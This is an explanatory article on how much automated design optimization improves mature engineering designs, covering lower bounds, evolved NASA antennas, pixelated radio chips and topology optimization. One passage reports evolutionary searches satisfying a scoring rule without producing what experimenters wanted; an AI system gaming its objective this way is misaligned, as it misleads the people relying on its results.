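# How much automated design optimization has improved mature engineering designs

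## What is headroom in a design, and how is it measured?

Design optimization uses a computer to search for better versions of things people build, such as antennas, brackets, chip layouts or routines in a software library. An engineer states what the design must do and how to score it. A program then generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) applied one such method to the placement and wiring of computer components, and antenna researchers took up another in the early 1990s.

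Many searches start where nobody has tried hard before, so improvement is unsurprising. A mature design, by contrast, is one that specialists have refined for years, often with their own software, and that is in service or ready for it. Reported gains over expert designs vary widely. Linden, Hornby and colleagues measured 93% efficiency from a pair of computer-evolved spacecraft antennas, compared with 38% from a conventional pair. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, sped up the sorting of long lists by about 1.7%. To judge how much room for improvement the older designs had, one also has to know what the new designs were compared with and how good any design could possibly be.

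### The terms

The objective is the quantity that an optimizer tries to minimize or maximize. Defining it can take a lot of work. *AlphaEvolve*, a search system from Google DeepMind, needs only a scoring program and a starting point, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the experts who used it spent many months discovering which hidden constraints and scoring rules steered it toward valid solutions. When the real quantity is slow or expensive to measure, as it often is, engineers score a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. For example, chip designers compare layouts by estimated wire length long before anyone can measure how fast the finished chip runs.

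The baseline is the existing design or method that an improvement is measured against. It may be the design in service, the best published result, or a method that researchers rebuilt from a written description because its inventors never released the code.

A representation is the way a search encodes designs, and it determines which designs the search can reach. Linden and colleagues encoded their first antenna as instructions for bending a single wire arm, which the program copied three times around an axis. An antenna with that symmetry has a blind spot directly overhead. When NASA changed the orbit and began to require a signal there, further searching in the old encoding could not have found a suitable design, so the team switched to antennas with one arm.

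Headroom is the distance between the best design in use and the best design possible under the same requirements.

### A floor and a ceiling

Take a cost f that a designer wants to make small, such as weight, delay or power. Let f_b be the cost of the baseline, f_s the cost of the best design that a search found, and f* the cost of the best design possible. Let L be a lower bound, meaning that someone has proved that no design meeting the requirements can cost less than L. If the search succeeded, the four stand in a fixed order:

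L ≤ f* ≤ f_s < f_b

Headroom, as a fraction of the baseline, is (f_b − f*)/f_b. Usually nobody knows f*. But f_s is at least as large as f*, so putting f_s in its place can only shrink the fraction, and L is no larger than f*, so putting L in its place can only enlarge it. Hence

(f_b − f_s)/f_b ≤ headroom ≤ (f_b − L)/f_b

Headroom is at least the observed gain and at most the gain that the lower bound, L, allows. Suppose the baseline costs 100, a search finds a design that costs 92, and a proof shows that no design can cost less than 80. Headroom is then between 8% and 20%. Once engineers adopt the new design, 92 becomes the baseline, and headroom is between zero and 12/92, or about 13%. For a quantity that should be large, such as efficiency, the signs flip and an upper bound replaces L.

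If a search finds no improvement, the floor on headroom is zero, but that isn't evidence that the design is perfect, because the search may have been weak. Similarly, a ceiling far above the floor may be due more to a loose proof than to a poor design.

The same gain can be reported as two different percentages, because some authors divide it by the baseline's cost and others by the optimum's. If a method cuts the baseline's cost by a fraction r, that cost was at least a fraction r/(1 − r) above the optimum. A 20% cut therefore means that the old design cost at least 25% more than it had to.

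### Where lower bounds come from

Useful lower bounds are rare in engineering, because the proof has to cover every permitted design, including those nobody has thought of. For very small problems, a computer can check every candidate, as Mankowitz and colleagues did for the smallest of their sorting routines. For some larger problems, a mathematical proof is possible.

One of these arises in chips made of two stacked layers. Signals cross between the layers through tiny pads, which must sit on a regular grid. Layout software proposes an ideal position for each pad, usually off the grid, and a program called a legalizer then moves each pad to its own grid site while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Parani, Bezawada and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal HBT Legalization in Seconds*, computed solutions to 21 such problems, the largest with 39,814 pads, and proved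 that each solution was optimal.

The proof assigns a number u_i to every pad i and a number w_j of zero or more to every site j, chosen so that u_i − w_j never exceeds the distance from pad i to site j. The total distance in any legal assignment is then at least the sum of all u_i minus the sum of w_j over the occupied sites. Subtracting w_j for the empty sites too cannot raise this figure, so the sum of all u_i minus the sum of all w_j is a lower bound on the total distance of every legal assignment. If an actual assignment's total distance equals this bound, that assignment is optimal. In all 21 cases, the two numbers agreed to within rounding error.

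Parani and colleagues used the optima to check a published gain. Open3DBench, a public test suite for stacked chips, reports that a learned legalizer achieved average reductions of 22% and 19%, at two grid spacings, relative to an established "sliding-window" method, which solves small, overlapping regions exactly, one after another. Reductions that large are possible only if the sliding-window results were at least 28% and 24% above the optimum. Parani and colleagues rebuilt the method with its documented default settings and found that its results were 0.011% above the optimum on average and 0.119% at worst.

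This does not refute the published result. Parani and colleagues had neither the original code nor matching test data, and the inventors of the learned legalizer had found their own version of the sliding-window method to be about 3% above the optimum. But the exercise does show how easily headroom changes with the setup. Shrinking the windows from three tiles on a side to two left the rebuilt method as much as 34% above the optimum. Crowding also widened the gap, which reached 27.5% on some designs once pads filled more than about 58% of the sites. The objective mattered too. The certified optima minimize horizontal plus vertical distance. When Parani and colleagues scored them by straight-line distance instead, on the 16 cases where pads compete for sites, they found assignments that were better by roughly 2 to 10%. A headroom figure therefore means little without the baseline's settings,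 the objective and the operating conditions.

Headroom can also be measured on artificial problems built so that the best answer is known in advance. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2007) describes circuits made by packing identical square cells into a block and then wiring neighbours together, so that the shortest possible wiring is known. Leading layout tools at first used 60% to 150% more wire than necessary on these circuits, and later tools about 12% to 40% more. Real circuits, however, have parts of unequal size, empty space and long connections. When Cong and colleagues built circuits in which more than half of the connections were long, none of three leading tools exceeded the optimum by more than 7%. When they instead added large blocks and empty space, the average excess ranged from 20% for the best tool to 251% for the worst.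 It is unclear which of these figures applies to commercial chips. Cong and colleagues concede that the distance to the optimum can't be known for a real circuit, and for most mature designs only a lower bound is available.

### How the search methods work

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs. In each round it scores them, discards the worse ones and replaces them with altered copies and combinations of the better ones. It doesn't need a formula for the score, so it suits problems where the score comes from a simulator. Linden and colleagues simulated each candidate antenna and scored it by multiplying together penalties for reflected power and for weak or uneven signal in the required directions. Working without a formula makes the method widely applicable, but it requires many trials, often millions.

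Simulated annealing repeatedly alters one design. It always accepts a change that lowers the quantity being minimized, and it accepts a change that raises that quantity by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. With Δ = 1, the chance of accepting the worse design is about 90% at T = 10 and about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.1. The search can therefore escape a mediocre solution early in the run, and it settles as T falls. The name comes from metallurgy. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1993) explain in *Simulated Annealing* that the method imitates a solid that cools slowly enough to freeze in its lowest-energy state.

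Gradient-based optimization works when a design is described by continuous quantities, such as thicknesses, and the objective varies smoothly with them. The program calculates how a small change in each variable would affect the objective, then adjusts all the variables slightly in the direction that improves it. It can adjust millions of variables at once this way, far more than trial and error could handle. But the method stops at any design that every small change would make worse, even if a much better design exists further away, and it cannot directly handle either-or choices.

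Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the outcomes of its choices, so the designer has to recast the problem as a game. In AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind, each move adds one machine instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. A neural network learns to predict which moves are promising and what reward they will lead to, and a look-ahead search uses those predictions to choose each move. Because of these predictions, AlphaDev needed real timings for fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

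Language-model-guided program search is the newest of the five methods, and its outer loop is based on evolution. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function. The system puts earlier programs and their scores from a database into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit. The system then runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result. AlphaEvolve handles files of hundreds of lines using thousands of samples from the model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions. The user also chooses whether the evolving program is the design itself, a recipe that constructs the design or a search procedure that looks for it. The system can't be used on problems that can't be scored automatically, such as those that need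 laboratory work. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced that the company now sells access to the system through its cloud service.

A gain over the baseline design shows that there was headroom, whatever produced the gain, but it does not alone show how capable the search method is. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that rewrite their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which ran a random search with an equal budget for comparison.

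### From a part to the whole

Most searches improve one component. Suppose that a job takes time T, that one part of it accounts for a fraction p of that time, and that someone makes this part s times as fast. The untouched remainder still takes (1 − p)T, and the improved part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up of the whole:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A hypothetical payroll program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them sorting. Doubling the sorting speed saves 10 seconds, so the program finishes in 90 and runs 1.11 times as fast. Even if sorting took no time, the program would still need 80 seconds, a speed-up of 1.25. In general, if a part takes up a share p of the running time, improving that part alone can't speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p). The percentage saved in the whole is the percentage saved in the part multiplied by p, which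 here is 50% of 20%, or 10%.

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. He made the argument in 1967 in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, in words and without the formula. He was arguing against hopes that running many processors in parallel would bring unlimited speed. Data housekeeping made up 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and it had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size. A machine could therefore become only five to seven times faster, even if everything else were infinitely fast.

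The same arithmetic holds for weight, power, area or money, as long as the total is the sum of the parts. It overestimates the gain from speeding up a circuit outside a chip's slowest path, because that path sets the clock speed and the chip runs no faster. In an aircraft, it can underestimate the weight saved by a lighter wing, which lets engineers lighten the landing gear too.

### Four things that reports call an improvement

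Headroom can be measured only by comparing a design with a lower-cost one that meets the same requirements. The new design has to carry the same loads or pass the same tests as the old one, with the same materials and space. The floor formula applies only to this case.

Reaching an equal result with less labour improves the design process but not the design. Parani and colleagues' solver tied with the sliding-window method on 17 of their 21 problems and finished sooner on all of them, partly because it was written in a faster programming language. The evolved spacecraft antenna also took less staff time than the conventional one, but that benefit should be counted separately from its efficiency. Such savings can be very valuable, particularly when requirements change halfway through a project.

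Some results are better because a constraint has been removed. For example, a factory might now print in metal a bracket that it used to mill from a solid block. If software designs a printed version that weighs 30% less, part of that saving comes from the printer, so the fair baseline is the bracket that a good engineer would design for the same printer. In the notation above, removing a constraint allows new designs and so can lower f*. The search result may even fall below the L that someone proved for the old requirements. If the proof is sound, either the comparison has changed or somebody has made a mistake.

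The remaining kind of gain is an improvement only in a proxy for the quantity that matters. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, devotes a category to cases where evolution satisfied the scoring rule without producing what the experimenter wanted. Milder cases are routine. Mankowitz and colleagues call the length of a program "only a proxy" for its speed. Shorter programs tend to be faster in simple routines, but length is a poor guide to speed once a program contains branches, so for branching programs they trained on measured running time. The remedy is nearly always to measure the real quantity before announcing a gain, and the usual obstacle is cost.

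### Large gains and marginal ones

For a single part under unchanged requirements, a saving of 20% or more is large by ordinary engineering standards, and a saving of 1% or 2% is marginal. Savings that small are also close to measurement noise. Mankowitz and colleagues timed their final routines across 100 machines to separate real differences in speed from interference by other programs.

When a lower bound is known, the share of the headroom that the search recovered is a better measure than the raw percentage gain. In the earlier example, the search cut the cost from 100 to 92 and the lower bound was 80, so it recovered 8 of at most 20 available points, or at least 40%. By this measure, a gain of 1% can be a complete success if the lower bound is only 1% below the original cost.

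The apparent size of an improvement also depends on what it is measured against. A 20% saving in a part that accounts for 5% of a system's cost is a 1% saving in the system. An operator with a very large computing bill may value that 1% more than a smaller firm would value saving half of its own bill, but the amount of money saved reflects the size of the operation and does not measure how far the design was from its optimum.

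Theoretical results are often stated as exponents, so the improvement they represent depends on the size of the problem. If a method's work grows as n^k with problem size n, lowering the exponent by d divides the work by n^d. A reduction of 0.1 halves the work at n = 1,000 and cuts it to a quarter at n = 1,000,000. A reduction of 0.001 saves less than 1% at the smaller size and about 1.4% at the larger. Exponents also leave out constant factors. If the method with the exponent lower by 0.1 has a constant factor a thousand times larger, it needs less work only when n^0.1 exceeds 1,000. That requires n to be above 10^30, a problem too large for any computer to store.

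## Did machine-designed antennas and radio circuits beat those of experts?

The best-known hardware designed by an evolutionary algorithm is a bent-wire antenna that became a stock example in debates about AI. It flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006 to test new spacecraft technology, and it was the first evolved hardware in space. A contractor had designed an antenna for the same mission by conventional means, so engineers could test the two side by side.

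### What NASA asked for

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for the mission's antennas. Each had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. It had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209 MHz, using circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel.

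The antenna was hard to design because it needed both a wide beam and a wide range of frequencies. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction, relative to an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. NASA wanted a gain of at least 0 dBic, the strength of the imaginary antenna, at every angle from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis and all the way around it. On this logarithmic scale, 3 dBic is twice as strong. The antenna also had to accept nearly all the power that reached it along its cable. Engineers measure the reflected power with the voltage standing wave ratio, which is 1 when nothing is reflected. NASA's limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, which correspond to reflecting about 0.8% and 4% of the power.

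NASA also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain (2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°) toward the horizon, where the Earth would often be. The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, designed for this pattern. It built a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound around a common axis, and tuned it at the transmitting frequency for high gain between about 75° and 90°. The helix did not strictly meet the required pattern, but it came close to the desired one, and the mission's managers accepted it. The evolutionary team worked independently and designed for the required pattern, so the two antennas being compared were designed for different targets.

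### Two encodings and two scoring rules

The team used its experience with wire antennas to choose four identical arms at right angles before the search began, so the algorithm had to design only one arm.

It then ran two searches. In one, each design was a small program written using four kinds of command. One command added a wire of a given length and thickness and moved to its far end, and the other three turned the direction of travel about the x, y or z axis. The wire split in two wherever the program did. The other search didn't allow branching, and each design was a list of coordinates for the bends, so an arm of four segments took 12 numbers.

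The branching search gave each candidate a score F, which it tried to make small:

F = V × G × O

V penalizes reflection. It is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, each adjusted to push designs safely inside the limits. For instance, a receiving ratio v above 1.25 became v + 2(v − 1.25), so 1.5 counted as 2.0, and anything below 1.1 counted as 1.1. G and O depend on the gain in nearly 800 directions between 40° and 90°. G is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, and O is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction in which gain fell to about zero or lower.

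F can't fall below 1.21 (1.1 × 1.1), and any antenna that met all the targets with a little to spare would get that score, however much better it was. The search therefore aimed only for compliance with the targets, and its result is little evidence of how good an ST5 antenna could have been. The other search set a more demanding target for gain, penalizing the square of any shortfall below 3 dBic between 40° and 80°, but it didn't score reflection at all.

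A program called the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4, simulated every candidate. The spacecraft was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate thousands of times, so the team modeled it as an infinite flat sheet of metal and later re-simulated the promising designs on a plate the size of the real spacecraft. To allow for manufacturing errors, the branching search also scored each antenna several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Antennas that scored well despite these changes also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

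### Comparable, or more than twice as efficient?

The team built the best antenna from each search and tested the branching one in an echo-absorbing chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. It met the gain requirement, but its standing wave ratios were slightly above the limits, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They reported that the evolved antenna kept a gain of 2 to 4 dB over a wider range of angles than the helix. It also needed neither a matching network nor a phasing circuit, the extra electronics that feed a helix's four wires in the right sequence. They estimated that it took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix, but it was awkward to make without machines for bending and soldering the wire.

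Published comparisons of the evolved antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission with the contractor's antenna differ widely. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) call both evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, and the same phrase appears in an earlier chapter, *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. But when Linden, Hornby and colleagues tested efficiency on a mock-up of the spacecraft, two evolved antennas reached 93%, two of the contractor's helical antennas reached 38%, and one of each reached 80%.

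"Comparable" describes the original four-armed antennas, judged individually on the mission's requirements, chiefly gain pattern and reflection. The percentages describe pairs, because each satellite had one antenna on top and another underneath, and they can't be read as the efficiencies of single antennas. If each antenna simply contributed its own efficiency, the mixed pair should have reached about 66%, halfway between 38% and 93%, but it reached 80%. The helix's competitors would also probably not have called it "comparable" if a single helix wasted 62% of its power. How the two antennas interact on the spacecraft evidently matters, and losses in the helix's extra circuits may matter too.

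If efficiency has its usual meaning, the share of supplied power emitted as radio waves, two evolved antennas emitted about 2.4 times as much as two helices from the same supply. That is a large improvement, and efficiency matters on a small satellite. But neither team had made the efficiency of a pair its objective, and the contractor could quite possibly have done much better if NASA had asked for it. Not all three satellites flew in the 93% arrangement, because NASA flew three copies of the evolved antenna on satellites with six antenna positions between them. If it shared the copies out evenly, each satellite carried one evolved antenna and one of another kind, which would correspond to the 80% figure.

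### A change of orbit

The team's first antennas never flew because a change of orbit during their flight qualification ruled out the four-armed shape. According to the NASA document *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team needed only minimal changes to its algorithms, mostly to the scoring rules, and designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month of the orbit change. One of them went into space.

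The redesign for a revised requirement may be the project's strongest result, though the gain was in the design process, not the antenna. The team already had the simulator, the encodings and the experience of the first round, so it needed little more than computer time and a new prototype. Nobody appears to have timed a contractor on the same revision. The five person-months for the first helix would be an unfair comparison, because the laboratory would not have started its revision from nothing either.

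The baseline was also less mature than "expert design" suggests. Quadrifilar helices have a long history, but this one was a prototype from a single laboratory for one mission with an unusual combination of requirements. It had not been revised over years of use and complaints, as a mass-produced phone antenna has. The contractor stopped when the customer was satisfied. Such a design can have a lot of room for improvement through no fault of its designers, so improving it is weaker evidence than an equal gain over a product that competing firms had refined for decades.

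### The Mars Odyssey helix

Lohn, Kraus and colleagues (2002) used a somewhat tougher benchmark, the helical antenna aboard NASA's Mars Odyssey spacecraft. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*, they evolved a replacement of the same type that was a quarter of the size. Its average gain was 93% higher at 400 MHz and 48% higher at 438 MHz.

These gains were most likely simulated. The abstract describes experiments with an algorithm but mentions no prototype or chamber test, and the original was already in flight, so no one could have measured the two together on the spacecraft. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the underlying figures. A 93% improvement is about 2.9 dB if it refers to power, but the change in power could be quite different if the percentage refers to the decibel figures themselves.

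One reason for the improvement may be that the search evaluated each candidate with the surrounding structure in the model. Nearby metal bends an antenna's signal in ways that designers find very hard to predict, but a simulator can calculate the effect if the metal is included in its input. The other half of the same study gives a sense of how much improvement is left after the easy gains. The team evolved Yagi-Uda antennas, the rows of parallel rods familiar from rooftops. The gain of their main beam was at least 7.8% higher than that of earlier Yagi-Uda antennas, which had also come from evolutionary algorithms.

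### How much room physics leaves

Antennas are unusual among engineering products in that physicists have proved bounds on them, some of which apply to every possible shape. Lan Jen Chu, an engineer at MIT, derived the most famous one in 1948. Draw the smallest sphere that encloses the antenna. Whatever the metal inside looks like, the field outside is a sum of standard spherical waves, and each of these has to store a certain amount of energy near the sphere in order to radiate a given power. The ratio of stored to radiated energy is called Q, and a high Q means that the antenna works only over a narrow band, roughly 1/Q of its operating frequency. If a is the sphere's radius, λ the wavelength and k = 2π/λ, then for a loss-free antenna with a single linear polarization

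Q ≥ 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka)

At ka = 0.5, the lowest Q that any search could find is 10. Halving the antenna's radius raises this minimum to 68, which cuts the maximum bandwidth from a tenth of the operating frequency to about a seventieth.

Human designers have already come close to the lowest possible Q for small wire antennas wound on a sphere. In 2004 the antenna engineer Steven Best described a small spherical helix whose Q was about 1.5 times Chu's bound. Two years later Herbert Thal showed that wires confined to the surface of a sphere can't do appreciably better, because Chu had assumed no stored energy inside the sphere and real wires always store some there.

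Chu's sphere is a poor fit for an antenna that must be flat or long. More recent work, such as that of Mats Gustafsson and Sven Nordebo in 2013, limits how well an antenna can perform in a region of any shape. Every antenna works through the electric current flowing in its metal, so one can look for the best pattern of current that would fit in the region instead of comparing antenna shapes. Many versions of this problem are convex, which means that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best of all. No antenna that fits in the region can outperform that solution, but the limit may be too generous, since a real antenna usually takes its power at a single point and might be unable to produce the ideal current.

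Chu's bound rules out nothing that ST5 needed, because the cylinder NASA allowed has a ka of about 16 at the receiving frequency, which puts the lower limit on Q at about 0.06. Conservation of energy gives a more useful limit. An antenna can't radiate more power than it is fed, so its gain averaged over all directions is at most 1. The band between 40° and 80° from the axis covers (cos 40° − cos 80°)/2 of the sphere, or 29.6%. Even if all the power were spread evenly over that band, the gain there would be 1/0.296, which is 3.4 times that of an antenna radiating equally in all directions, or 5.3 dBic.

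NASA required a gain of 0 dBic. An antenna that kept to 2 dBic or more throughout the band would be within 3.3 dB, or a factor of 2.1, of the physical limit of 5.3 dBic. The true gap would be smaller, because that limit assumes a beam that cuts off sharply at 40° and 80°, which no antenna of that size can produce. Two helices were 38% efficient and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient, which closed 89% of the gap to the 100% limit. A far more capable designer could raise efficiency by at most another 7 percentage points.

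Antenna size matters more on Mars Odyssey. At 400 MHz, ka reaches 1 at a radius of about 12 cm, so shrinking an antenna to a quarter of its size could bring it to Chu's bound. An even smaller successor might have to give up bandwidth or efficiency.

### Radio chips drawn as pixels

Researchers have since extended the same idea from wire antennas to the chips that send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. On such a chip, shaped pieces of metal called passives carry the signal from one transistor to the next and on to the antenna. Engineers normally choose a known shape, such as a spiral or a transformer, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the space into a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, and lets software choose the pattern. Even a grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ patterns, a number with 98 digits.

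The search is slow because each pattern needs a lengthy electromagnetic simulation. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) reports that one tile-flipping method found competitive designs after 250 to 500 simulations, but that each design took 6 to 10 hours and the layouts needed repair where flips had broken connections. Sengupta's group trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern would behave, so the search could use the network instead of a simulation for most of its trials. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) argues that there is no reason to suppose the shapes in the engineers' library are close to the best possible.

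The group tested this by using its software to design the metal network at the output of a power amplifier, the circuit that drives the antenna. The amplifier delivered between 16.7 and 19.5 dBm, or about 47 to 89 milliwatts, over a band from 30 to 94 GHz. Its power-added efficiency, the share of the supplied electrical power converted into added signal power, was between 16% and 24.7%. Liu, Karahan and Sengupta say the band was wider than that of any other reported silicon amplifier at such frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20%.

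This baseline is stronger than a single contractor's prototype because it covers a whole field's published work. But the record is for bandwidth within a class that the designers defined. The 20% threshold applies to peak efficiency, and this amplifier's efficiency fell to 16% in parts of its band. The comparison also mixes the effect of the pixel pattern with the effects of the transistors and the manufacturing process. Isolating the pattern's effect would require an expert to design the best conventional network with the same transistors and area.

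In a 2026 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, summarized in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), Sengupta makes the broader claim that his group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. He also writes that the newest system, a diffusion model like those that generate images, takes about six minutes to produce a structure ready for manufacture. Sengupta is assessing his own group's work, and the 2023 amplifier supports only the bandwidth claim.

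A second group, at the University of Southern California (USC), works without a neural network. Gruet (2026) describes its method in a university press release, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. The doctoral student Vinay Chenna starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and flips tiles at random on up to seven stacked layers of metal. After every flip, Chenna runs a full simulation and keeps the change if the circuit improves. Chenna avoids machine learning on the grounds that producing enough training data for so many layers would take decades. A commercial foundry has made the chips, and Gruet reports that the power amplifiers are over 30% efficient. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that amplifiers of this kind, operating at around 100 GHz, had a measured peak efficiency above 30% at more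 than 17.3 dBm and occupied less than 0.08 square millimetres.

Hossein Hashemi, the professor who supervises the work, says that the computer's designs are better than conventional ones and that he can't explain why. He has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, so his opinion is worth taking seriously, but he is hardly neutral about his own student's method. Neither the press release nor the amplifier abstract compares the new circuits with a named conventional design.

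Ranking the two groups by efficiency alone would be misleading, because efficiency tends to fall as bandwidth increases. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode and Robert Fano worked out how well any loss-free network, whatever its shape, can match a transistor to its load. If the transistor's output behaves like a resistance R in parallel with a capacitance C, and the network must cover a band of angular frequencies of width B, then the fraction of the voltage reflected can't be held below e^(−π/(BRC)) throughout the band. A network at this limit that reflects 1% of the power must reflect 10% if the band is twice as wide. The same limit could be applied to pixel patterns, and a design's distance from it would show how much room for improvement remains better than a comparison with earlier amplifiers would.

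Some automated designs still use human templates. The programme of the International Microwave Symposium (IMS) lists an amplifier from ETH Zürich and Mitsubishi Electric whose pixel design had a "template-seeded" start. Nagulu (2026), in *TACS-RF*, kept the templates and automated the engineer's work. A language model operating standard design software laid out most of a transmitter for 240 to 251 GHz, whose parts include a textbook oscillator and a bowtie antenna. Its output power of 5.1 to 6.3 dBm is simulated and has no human design for comparison, so the achievement, as with the ST5 redesign, is in saving labour.

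Pixel searches can stop at a layout even when changing a dozen or fewer tiles would improve it. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, text versions of seven layouts that had failed their specifications. A genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, had produced the layouts. The model worked out an equivalent circuit for each one and proposed repairs. It could change at most 12 of the 324 tiles and see the results of five simulations. In simulation, its repairs improved all seven layouts and brought five within specification.

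## How much weight does topology optimization remove from structures?

Published weight savings from topology optimization range from 2% for an airliner's wing to 84% for a bracket on a jet engine. The method computes where to put material in a given space so that a load-bearing structure is as stiff or as light as possible. It goes back to a 1988 article by Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi.

### How the density method works

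A structure may have a billion elements, far too many to flip one at a time. The density method, the most common form of topology optimization, lets each element be partly full, so that it can use gradients to adjust all of them at once. Sigmund (2000), in *A 99 line topology optimization code*, fitted it into a very short program, and Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, published a faster successor of the same length. The programs follow these steps:

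1. Divide the available space into small elements and give each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). At first every element has the same density, such as 0.5 if the structure may fill half of the space.
2. Give each element a stiffness E(ρ) = ρ^p·E₀, where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material.
3. Assemble these stiffnesses into one large matrix K(ρ) and solve Ku = f, where f is the load and u is the displacement of every corner of every element.
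4. Calculate the compliance, c = uᵀK(ρ)u. The goal is the smallest c that the volume limit allows.
5. Calculate each element's sensitivity, the rate at which c changes as the element's density rises: ∂c/∂ρ_e = −p·ρ_e^(p−1)·E₀·(u_eᵀk₀u_e). Here u_e holds the displacements of the element's own corners, and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of an element made of material with a stiffness of 1.
6. Filter the sensitivities (or, in the newer program, the densities) by averaging each element with its neighbours within a chosen radius.
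7. Raise the density where extra material helps most, lower it elsewhere, keep the total volume at the limit, and return to step 2 until the densities stop changing.

Compliance is the load multiplied by the distance it moves, so a structure with low compliance is stiff. The sensitivities take almost no extra computation, because the slow calculation in step 3 already supplies the displacements the formula needs. In step 7, Sigmund's program multiplies each density by √(−(∂c/∂ρ_e)/λ) and searches for the value of λ that gives the required total volume. Elements whose sensitivity is larger than λ in magnitude gain material and the others lose it, but each density changes by at most 0.2 per round. Without the filter, the program tends to produce checkerboards of full and empty elements, whose stiffness the simulation overestimates.

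The exponent p gets rid of partly filled elements, which can't be cut from solid metal. With p = 1, a half-density element would be half as stiff as a solid one, and the program would leave large areas partly filled. With p = 3, it is only an eighth as stiff but still uses half the material, so the program gets a better result by filling some elements and emptying others. A much higher p would penalize partly filled elements more, but it would also make the search more likely to settle early on a poor layout. There is also a physical argument for 3. In *Material interpolation schemes in topology optimization* (1999), Bendsøe and Sigmund derived conditions under which a real composite of metal and holes could have the stiffness that the formula assigns to it. For a material with a Poisson's ratio of 1/3 (a measure of how much it narrows when stretched, and a typical value for metals), p must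 be at least 3. Even so, *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) calls 3 a "magic" choice.

Setting p = 1 also gives a rigorous lower bound on compliance. The problem is then convex, like the antenna-current problem, so a program can find the global optimum. Completely full and completely empty elements have the same stiffness whatever p is, so no design made only of them can have a lower compliance than the p = 1 optimum on the same grid. The bound covers only stiffness under the loads in the model. With p = 3 the program can get stuck at a local optimum, so engineers usually begin near 1 and raise p gradually.

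The method maximizes stiffness for a fixed amount of material, so any weight saving has to be calculated from the gain in stiffness. If a new layout has 10% less compliance for the same amount of metal, engineers can make every part about 10% thinner and return to the old compliance. This calculation works for plates and bars that are pulled or pushed along their length, but not for plates in bending, because their stiffness falls with the cube of their thickness.

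### The least a structure can weigh

Suppose a bar of length L hangs from a ceiling and carries a force F, and its material can safely bear a stress (force per unit area) of σ. The bar's cross-sectional area must be at least F/σ, so its volume must be at least FL/σ. Optimization cannot remove material from a uniform bar of exactly that volume, because all of the material already bears the maximum safe stress.

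A solid block in bending contains a lot of material that can be removed. An example is a rectangular beam of length L and depth h that sticks out from a wall and carries a load F at its free end. The stress is greatest at the top and bottom surfaces and zero halfway between them, so material near the middle carries little of the bending load. Bending is also greatest at the wall, so a uniform beam is thicker than necessary everywhere else. If the maximum allowed stress is σ, the uniform beam needs a volume of 6FL²/(σh). A lighter design has one strip along the top and another along the bottom, both thickening toward the wall, joined by diagonal members at 45°. If every piece is stressed to σ, the volume is about FL²/(σh) + 2FL/σ. For a beam ten times as long as it is deep, that is 80% less than the block.

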